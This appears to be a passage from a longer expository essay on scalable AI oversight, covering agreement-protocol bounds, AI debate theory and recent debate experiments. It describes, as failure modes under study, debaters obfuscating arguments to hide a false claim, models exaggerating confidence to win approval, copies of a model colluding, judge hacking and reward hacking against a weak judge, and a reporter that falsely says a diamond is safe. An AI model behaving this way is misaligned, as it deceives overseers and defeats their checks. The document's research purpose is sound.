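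Aumann's theorem doesn't include a limit on how long agreement takes. Scott Aaronson supplied one, which Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, summarises. Two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order

1/(δε²)

For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this is 2,000 times some constant. The formula does not depend on the amount of evidence, so the limit is the same whether the model has read ten pages or ten million.

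This is because, whenever the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, hearing the other side's estimate raises the average square of the listener's estimate by roughly δε². That average can't exceed 1, since the estimates can't, so this can happen only about 1/(δε²) times. The messages can also be very short. Nayebi describes a version in which an agent says only whether its estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an onlooker who has heard the whole conversation but has no evidence of its own. The limit on the number of messages is of the same order.

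However, two sides can agree without learning what they need to know. Suppose the diamond is safe exactly when two switches are in the same position, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The overseers can see one switch and the model can see the other. Both give a probability of 1/2 that the diamond is safe, so they agree immediately and have no reason to continue. If the model had instead output the position of its switch, that one bit would have been enough for the overseers to work out whether the diamond was safe.

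### The cost of many objectives

Nayebi drops the assumption of a common prior, which is unrealistic for two people and even more so for a person and a machine. In Nayebi's protocol, the agents first exchange estimates until their evidence is divided finely enough to be consistent with some common prior, and only then proceed as Aaronson's do. For two agents and one quantity, the number of messages is at most of order

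*D* + 1/(ε²δ²)

where *D* is the number of situations that could arise. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a situation, *D* is more than a billion. The great advantage of Aaronson's result, that the length doesn't depend on how much there is to know, is then lost. This is only an upper limit, so a shorter protocol may exist.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which holds even with a common prior. There are *N* agents and *M* *objectives*, each a separate quantity on which all of them must agree to within ε. For some objectives, every protocol must exchange a number of bits of at least the order of

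*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

To prove it, Nayebi gives each agent a random whole number and asks the agents to estimate a fixed fraction of the sum. If one agent sends another only *t* bits about its number, there are 2ᵗ possible messages, and the receiver's estimate falls within the tolerance ε with probability at most 2ε × 2ᵗ. For a tolerance of 0.001 and a 5% chance of failure, *t* must be at least 9.

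Nine bits is very little, but each objective has its own numbers, so the number of bits needed rises in proportion to *M*. With one overseer, one model and a million objectives, the minimum is about 9 million bits, or almost three days of speech. An overseer who wanted agreement on every combination of 30 features would have more than a billion objectives, which would take more than seven years. Agreement takes little communication when the overseer has already chosen the few quantities that matter, but the unasked question about the access codes would not be among them.

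The factor *N*² is less convincing. Nayebi adds the nine bits over every pair of agents, which comes to 1,710 bits for one objective and 20 agents. But agents can pass on what they hear. In Nayebi's example, 19 agents could each send a rounded 9-bit number to the twentieth, who could send the total back to each of them in 14 bits. That takes 437 bits, which suggests that adding up the pairs counts some communication more than once. This makes no difference with a single overseer and a single model, and the extra communication needed for more objectives doesn't depend on it.

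Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power and noisy messages. They can still agree with high probability, but the time they need can grow exponentially with the number of situations, agents and tasks.

### Agreeing quickly on a poor decision

The two switches are an extreme example of a wider problem. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) study two parties who each see part of the evidence and talk before a third party chooses an action. All three receive the same reward, between −1 and 1, so nobody has a reason to lie. Bedaywi and colleagues compare the reward from reaching agreement with the game's communication complexity *C*, the fewest bits needed for the best decision.

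In some games, both parties agree almost at once on which action seems best but earn no more than 2^(−*C*/2), where *C* is the number of well-chosen bits that would be enough for the best decision. If *C* is 20, they may earn less than 0.001.

Further conversation may also change both parties' minds after an early agreement. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore define *lasting agreement* as the point after which the agreed action never changes. Lasting agreement guarantees a reward of at least 2^(−*C*/2), but reaching it can take many rounds. In some games that need only a small, fixed number of bits, the number of rounds is proportional to the number of observations each party could have made. With a million possible observations, that could mean about a million rounds, although either party could state its exact observation in 20 bits.

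Earlier researchers had shown that agreement leads to good decisions under extra conditions, such as when the two parties' pieces of evidence are substitutes rather than complements. The switches don't meet this condition, because neither is useful without the other. Bedaywi and colleagues show that several of these conditions imply that a short protocol exists, and they give a method for finding one directly.

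Their method sorts each party's observations into a limited number of groups. It chooses the groups so that, for any action and any rectangle of observations, replacing the rewards by group averages changes the expected reward by at most ε. The expected reward from a one-bit conversation then differs by at most 4ε between the simplified game and the original. The parties tell each other only which groups their observations belong to, and the number of bits this takes does not depend on how many observations are possible.

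However, it can be much greater than *C*. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP), no efficient method can always find an optimal protocol with fewer than 2^(*C* − 2) bits. When *C* is 20, a protocol found by an efficient method may therefore need 262,144 bits. This weakens premise 5, since a short protocol is of little use to overseers who can't find it.

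The method's running time also grows with the number of possible observations, and the method requires the probability of each pair of observations. These requirements are reasonable for a doctor and a diagnostic program with a few thousand possible findings each. But the activations at one layer for one token can take up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, so overseers could not apply the method to them directly.

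### When the estimate also decides

Agreement protocols assume that each side announces its real estimate, which is doubtful if a high estimate gets the model permission to act. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* considers this case and shows that overseers can sometimes account for the model's exaggeration instead of preventing it.

Suppose a model reports the probability that its plan will succeed and is later penalized by the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true probability is *p* and the model reports *r*, exaggerating increases its expected penalty by (*r* − *p*)². The overseers want to approve plans whose true probability of success is above 0.6, and approval gives the model a reward of 0.04.

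If the overseers approved every announcement above 0.6, a model with a true probability of 0.5 would announce slightly more than 0.6, because it would lose only about 0.01 by lying. They should instead set the bar at 0.8. A model at 0.6 would then lose 0.2² = 0.04 by announcing 0.8, which is exactly what approval is worth. A model at 0.7 would lose only 0.01, so it would exaggerate, while a model at 0.5 would lose 0.09, so it would tell the truth. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* proves that overseers who set the bar this way approve exactly the right plans, even though many of the announcements are false.

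The overseers must know how much the model values approval. Here that value can't be more than 0.16, because above that even a bar at 1 would be too low. They must also be able to see whether the plan succeeded, and the vault's overseers can't.

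## Debate and the small part of it a judge must read

Overseers who can't check a model's answer can reward a second model for finding flaws in it. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the one that convinces the judge is rewarded. Premise 5 depends on how little the judge can read and still reach the right verdict.

### Hearing two facts out of five

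A judge with little time needs rules that make a short debate informative. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) looks for the best rules in a small example. Five facts bear on a decision, and each favours either Ana or Ben. The right verdict goes to whoever has at least three facts in their favour. Ana and Ben know all five facts, but the judge knows none and has time to hear only two. The debaters can't lie, and each can cite only facts that favour them.

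The five facts can fall in 32 ways. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of these lead the listener to the wrong verdict:

| Rules of the debate | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Ana wins if she can cite any two facts | 10 |
| Ana wins if she can cite two facts from the same group | 4 |
| Ana and Ben each cite one fact at the same time | 5 |
| Ana cites one fact, then Ben replies with one | 3 |

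If the listener accepts any two facts, Ana wins wrongly in all ten cases where she has exactly two. The listener does better by putting facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and asking for two from the same group. If Ana has three facts, at least two must share a group, so she never loses a case she should win. She wins wrongly only when her only two facts are one of the four pairs that share a group. No rule with a single speaker makes fewer than four mistakes.

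Letting both speak at once is slightly worse. Under one of the best rules, the listener imagines the five facts in a circle, and Ben wins if he cites a fact next to Ana's. Suppose Ana has facts 1 and 2 and Ben has the other three. Ben can beat fact 1 with fact 5 and fact 2 with fact 3, but he has to guess which one Ana will cite, so each of them wins half the time. Ten of the 32 cases depend on a guess like this, so the listener makes five mistakes on average.

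When they take turns, the listener can make only three mistakes by using this rule:

| If Ana cites fact | Ben wins only by replying with fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Ana wrongly wins when she has only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4, and she wrongly loses when she has facts 1, 3 and 5. The rule works because the listener learns from what Ben can't cite. If Ana cites fact 1 and Ben replies with fact 4, the listener concludes that fact 2 also favours Ana.

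All five facts carry equal weight, yet only some replies count. People seem to reason this way too. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine debating whether education was improving in the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with an improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another group of 62 chose Brussels.

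However, the best rule is hard to state in ordinary words. A listener who can distinguish only "Far East" cities from the rest might require Ben to answer each city with another of the same kind. That rule makes seven mistakes, more than the listener would make by hearing Ana alone. A limited vocabulary can therefore remove the advantage of hearing both sides.

Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a debate that always gives the right result. Ana lists three facts that she claims are on her side, and Ben wins only if he can show that one of them favours him. Unlike the earlier rules, this one lets Ana make false claims, but any false claim gives Ben a way to win. The listener has to check at most one fact. With a million and one facts, Ana would list 500,001, and Ben could identify a false claim in 20 bits.

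### Pixels and board games

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Language models were too weak to argue in words at the time, so the researchers tried the idea on pictures. In a game described by Quanta Magazine, two models saw an image of the number 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model that acted as judge. After six rounds the judge guessed correctly.

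The theoretical argument for debate came from the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge with limited time can check some answers that would take far too long to find. For example, a model can supply values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, which proves that the conditions can all hold at once. Other questions have no known short proof. To prove that White can force a win in a board game, a model would have to supply a reply to everything Black might do.

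Two models can settle whether White can force a win by playing the game. One claims that White can and plays White, and the other denies it and plays Black. The judge checks that the moves are legal and sees who wins. If both play perfectly, the model that made the true claim wins, even though the judge follows only one of the many possible games.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge with a reasonable amount of time can settle a very large class of problems in this way. The class, called PSPACE, contains every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. ("Reasonable" here means that the amount grows polynomially with the length of the question.)

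The result assumes that the debaters can find the winning moves. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a model may not learn a winning strategy even if one exists. They also think that advanced AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from facts it has learned about the world than from greater computing power. If so, the models in a debate would be more like the vault's predictor than like perfect players of a very hard game.

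### Judging a computation from 57 bits

Even in the board game, the judge must follow a whole game. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate a judge needs to read. They define a question's *debate query complexity* as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question's input and the debate transcript together, to decide correctly no matter what a dishonest debater does. The measure does not count how much the debaters write.

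Their main tool is *cross-examination*, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single faulty step. They describe a computation as a circuit of *gates*, each of which turns two bits into one. An "and" gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an "or" gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

Suppose the vault has three sensors, A, B and C, and its alarm should sound if at least two have tripped. Sensors A and C have tripped, so their bits are 1 and B's is 0. The alarm should sound, but Ana wants the judge to believe that it shouldn't. She writes a false value for gate 3 and lets the error carry through to the output:

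| Gate | What it computes | True value | Ana's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A or B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C and gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (output) | gate 1 or gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

Ben names gate 3, which takes two bits because there are four gates. The judge reads Ana's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, sensor C and gate 2. Both inputs are 1, so the gate should output 1, and Ana loses. The judge has read five bits, more than the three sensors contain, so cross-examination doesn't help with a problem this small. It becomes useful as the computation grows.

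With *s* gates, the debate goes as follows when Ana claims that the output is 0 and Ben claims that it is 1:

1. Ana writes down a value for every gate.
2. Ben names one gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's name, Ana's value for it and the values of its two inputs.
4. The judge rules for Ben if the value does not follow from the inputs, or if Ben named the output gate and Ana wrote 1 there. Otherwise the judge rules for Ana.

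If the output is 0, Ana can write every value truthfully. Each gate's value then follows from its inputs, so Ben loses whichever gate he names.

If the output is really 1 and Ana writes 1 for the output gate, Ben wins by naming that gate. If she writes 0 instead, that value is wrong, so Ben can go through the gates in the order of the computation and find the first one with a wrong value. Its inputs must be right, because they come either from earlier gates or from the question itself, where the judge can look them up. A wrong value can't follow from right inputs, so Ben names that gate and wins.

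Naming one gate out of *s* takes log₂ *s* bits, rounded up, and the judge reads three more. Debate query complexity is therefore at most

log₂ *s* + 3

Running the model with 8 billion parameters on a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 trillion multiplications, each followed by an addition. Each multiplication and its addition take roughly a thousand gates, so the whole computation has about 10¹⁶ gates. Ben can name any of them in 54 bits, so the judge reads 57 bits in all, the amount of information in a second and a half of speech. A computation twice as long would add one bit.

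With cross-examination, Ana still has to write a value for every gate, which takes 10¹⁶ bits, or 1.25 million gigabytes. Ben may still have to redo the whole computation to find her error.

In a circuit with few levels, the debaters can avoid writing out the gates by working down from the output. If Ana says that an "and" gate outputs 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, so she names one. If she says that the next gate, an "or" gate, also outputs 0, Ben names an input that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the question, which the judge looks up. For a circuit that combines a million bits in 20 levels, the judge reads 21 bits, which are nearly the whole transcript. The judge follows a path down a tree, as in the road-sign example, but here the debaters choose the turns.

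An opponent also makes it easier to verify that two texts are the same. When Ana and Ben could each see only one text of 17,000 bits, proving that the texts matched took 17,000 bits. Suppose instead that both debaters see both texts and the judge can look up any bit of either one. Ana claims that the texts match, and Ben tries to name a position where they differ. Naming a position takes 15 bits, and the judge reads two more to check it. If Ben can't name one, the texts match.

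### Everything that debate can decide

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the bound to every question that a debate can settle in reasonable time. The judge's reasoning about a long debate is also a computation, so after the debate Ana writes out every step the judge would take in reading the whole transcript. Ben either accepts this or names a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Since the full reasoning would take a reasonable number of steps, the judge needs to read only O(log *n*) bits for a question of *n* bits, or at most a constant multiple of log *n*.

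Conversely, efficient debate can settle any question that a judge can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits of the transcript. Across all the ways the debate might go, such a judge can look at only a limited number of places in the transcript. The debaters can leave out the rounds that the judge would never look at, and what remains is short enough to judge in reasonable time. The two kinds of debate therefore settle exactly the same questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this class PSPACE/poly because it is PSPACE with a fixed set of instructions added for each length of question.

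They also prove that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach every one of them. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach only about half a million different bits across all possible debates, so the judge must read at least 20. Random choices, which greatly shortened the comparison of two texts, can save at most about three bits here.

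Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. That is close to their lower bound, but the upper bound can be higher. If a computation on a million bits takes 10^18 gates, cross-examination requires the judge to read up to 63 bits. The difference hardly matters to a human judge, who could hear 20 or 63 bits in under two seconds.

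### What the judge takes for granted

The bound on what the judge reads depends on these assumptions:

1. Ana, Ben and the judge agree beforehand on which computation answers the question.
2. The judge can check any single step without making a mistake.
3. The judge can look up any bit of the input.
4. Ben is able to find a faulty step, and he wants to report it.

Developers could meet these assumptions if the question were what a network outputs, because they know the computation, can easily check each gate, and have both the text and the weights. The last assumption is the most demanding. In the theorem, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge must read when that power is limited. Ben must also want Ana to lose, but two copies of one model with the same goals might prefer to cooperate.

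The vault's overseers want to know whether the diamond is actually safe. Suppose Ana claims that the reporter's answer is "the diamond is safe". With 57 bits, a judge could verify that the reporter gives this answer when it reads the predictor's activations. But a human simulator also gives this answer after a well-hidden theft, so the judge would have verified only that the answer was computed correctly, even though it is false.

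Cross-examination can greatly reduce how much of a computation the judge has to read, but the judge still has to know what the result means. To decide whether the diamond is safe, the debaters would need a direct translator for the predictor's activations that the judge accepted as correct, and ontology mismatch makes such a translator hard to find.

Judges also make mistakes, especially when the steps are matters of opinion, and these mistakes can do far more damage in a debate than in ordinary learning from labelled examples. Lechner and colleagues study learning problems in which a model would make at most *d* mistakes if the judge were always right. If the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong, the number of mistakes the model makes can grow in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning, *k* wrong labels lead to only about *k* extra mistakes when *k* is large.

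Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually choose among several winning arguments. A correct verdict therefore does not determine what else the judge takes away from the debate.

### Obfuscated arguments

Most questions that overseers care about have no agreed circuit. In a *recursive* debate, Ana instead supports her answer with several smaller claims. Ben challenges one of them, Ana supports it with still smaller claims, and they continue until a person can judge a claim directly.

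Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a computer program. Ben claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Ana traces the function step by step, and Ben disputes only the step where it calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). Ana cites the library's documentation, and Ben replies that the working system uses a different version of the library. A person can look up the version and decide who is right without understanding the rest of the program.

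Debate works if the honest debater can find the flaw in the opponent's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can tell which one is false. Researchers now call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Suppose, for example, that Ana claims a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Ben can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, which are impractical to find. Ana divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller factor lies in one range. Ben knows this but has to guess which claim is false, and his chance of being right is one in a million. Ana doesn't need to know the factors either.

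A judge could run the quick test too, but a harder question may have no test that the judge understands. The judge also can't simply distrust long lists of subclaims, because an honest Ana defending a real prime could offer the same list. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation emerged without prompting in the experiments that Barnes reported.

Cross-examination avoids the problem only because the theorem assumes Ben has unlimited computing power. An earlier protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*, avoids the problem by having Ana write out a complete argument that a person could check at any point. For the program, she would have to explain every piece of code in advance, which loses much of what made recursive debate attractive.

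### Estimates in place of a single objection

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first proposed in 2025, no longer requires Ben to find the false claim. It goes as follows:

1. Ana, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Ben, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Ana picks one subclaim and says whether Ben's probability for it is too high or too low.
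4. They go on to debate that subclaim in the same way.

If neither of them can find a flaw in the probabilities, Ben wins. In the prime example, he can give each range a 99.9999% probability of containing no factor. Nobody could give a better estimate without knowing where the factor is. Ana cannot show that any of his numbers is wrong, so her obfuscated argument fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Ben can always produce probabilities that Ana can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computing than she does. However, some honest arguments also fail, because they depend on differences too small for a person to assess. If the number really were prime, the right probability for each range would be 100%, but Ana could not convince a human judge that 99.9999% was too low.

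The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if she has a *stable* argument, one in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the truth of the main claim. She needs only one such argument. To show that a number is prime, she could use a standard test that starts from a randomly chosen number. A prime always passes, while any other number passes at most a quarter of the time. If Ana claims that the number passed a hundred such tests, being wrong about a few of them would not change the conclusion.

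An honest Ben can defeat a false claim even when the argument is unstable. Stability affects how many true claims the protocol accepts, so overseers who relied on the protocol would reject some good answers but would not, on average, accept bad ones. Whether that loss is tolerable depends on how often good answers have stable arguments, which nobody has measured for the questions overseers would ask.

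The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and corrected the definition, which now uses the probability of each subclaim on its own rather than its probability given the others.

Even the corrected theorem has limits as a guide to training. It guarantees the right result only on average over many questions, so Ben may lose on some of them. He can also prepare the right probabilities only once Ana's way of arguing is fixed, but in real training both models change together.

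### A protocol that tests how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits for the same class of problems. Ana splits her claim into subclaims and marks each as true or false. Ben may object that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and he wins if he can show this. Otherwise he picks a subclaim, and they debate it in the same way.

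In one example, Ana makes a statistical assumption and says that most of the published research supports it. Suppose there are 99 relevant papers and she claims that 66 support her. If her main claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Ben checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching a lie. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single false one would be enough to change the result, and Ben's chance would fall to one in 50. He could then object that the argument was too fragile.

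They measure this fragility with a number *ρ*, which is 4 for the first argument. Ben can always choose subclaims so that his chance of catching a lie is at least 1/*ρ* at each level, and therefore at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ over *d* levels. With five levels and a *ρ* of 4, his chance is at least 1 in 1,024 per attempt. About 4,700 attempts would bring the chance of missing the lie below 1%, while the bottom of the tree has 9.5 billion claims if each claim splits into 99 subclaims.

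Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters in this protocol, so Ben's best way of arguing no longer depends on how Ana argues. The guarantee also holds for each question separately.

Li, Xun and colleagues prove that any other protocol needs at least about *ρ*ᵈ requests for human judgment to find a flawed subclaim if it treats that judgment as a *black box*, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. Arguments that rest on human judgment in this way therefore cannot achieve the 57 bits of cross-examination. The example with five levels requires thousands of requests, and each further level multiplies that number by four. Developers could have a model predict most of the human verdicts, but they would then need a reason to trust the predictions.

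### Trials with a text the judge can't read

Researchers who test debate need to know the right answer themselves, and they need debaters that know something the judge doesn't. A common solution is to give the debaters a long text and hide it from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension tests. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo with access to the story argued for different answers over several rounds, and the judge saw only the arguments. The researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the best.

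The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. Debate did better than consultancy in this setting, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. People judged more accurately than language models did under every protocol. In earlier trials on the same kind of question, short debates did not significantly improve accuracy (2022), and debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4 (2023).

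In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates about long texts against copies of itself. The judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not produce a similar improvement. The difference is small, but the theory predicts it, since a persuasive liar does less harm when an opponent can answer.

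*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still used this design, with both debaters reading the text. It measured judge accuracy in debates between two identical copies of a model, so that neither side was more skilled. The debaters also swapped sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate outperformed consultancy on disputed factual claims with all five kinds of judge. Two language models without special instructions judged about as well as people, with accuracies of 69.8% and 70.7%. Models that imitated particular people reached 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating.

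The order of speaking matters more than Glazer and Rubinstein's example suggests. Their listener does best when the debaters take turns, because the listener's rule accounts for the order. A language model acting as judge applies no such rule, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that it can favour whoever speaks second. For this reason, later trials often have both debaters write at the same time.

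Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in the hidden-text trials weakens when the judge can also read the text. Some of the improvement must therefore come from debaters finding the relevant passages, not from better reasoning about them. Finding the right passage would help overseers who can't read a million tokens of documents. But a judge can understand a quoted story passage because it is in plain English, whereas the vault's overseers would not understand the relevant activations if a debater quoted them.

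### Trials with a weaker judge

In several 2026 trials, the judge could see everything about the question, but the debaters were more capable than the judge. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve programming problems and logic puzzles and a second model of the same kind agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. Their score gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones.

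Elasky and colleagues found that adding the critic raised the score over consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, it changed almost nothing. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference, so a judge can read less.

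Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. The table gives the share of correct choices:

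| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, one at a time, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, one at a time, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People in groups, votes weighted, debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

People improved with debate but not with consultancy. Their accuracy with debate was still only 58%, where guessing would give 50%, so a single judge would be wrong on about four questions in ten. The people who read debates also started ten points lower than those who heard a consultant, so part of their gain may be a return towards 50%. The models started at 85%, probably because they already knew the subjects, which left debate few errors to correct. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to expect a weaker model to benefit as people do.

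Judging a debate once is also easier than judging it while the debaters learn how to win. A model trained against a fixed judge tends to find the judge's weaknesses, a problem called *judge hacking*. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated this training on code, puzzles and formal proofs by generating several answers and keeping the one the judge liked best. Where this misled the judge, more rounds of debate reduced the problem. Elasky and colleagues had seen no benefit from extra rounds, but their debaters were not adapting to the judge.

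In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, was the judge. Each side reasoned in private, so the judge saw only the finished solution and critique. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress, but the training relied on the judge's verdicts.

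Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because developers without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

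Debate worked only after the length of critiques was limited. In early experiments the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also keep a critic from explaining a real error that needs a longer critique.
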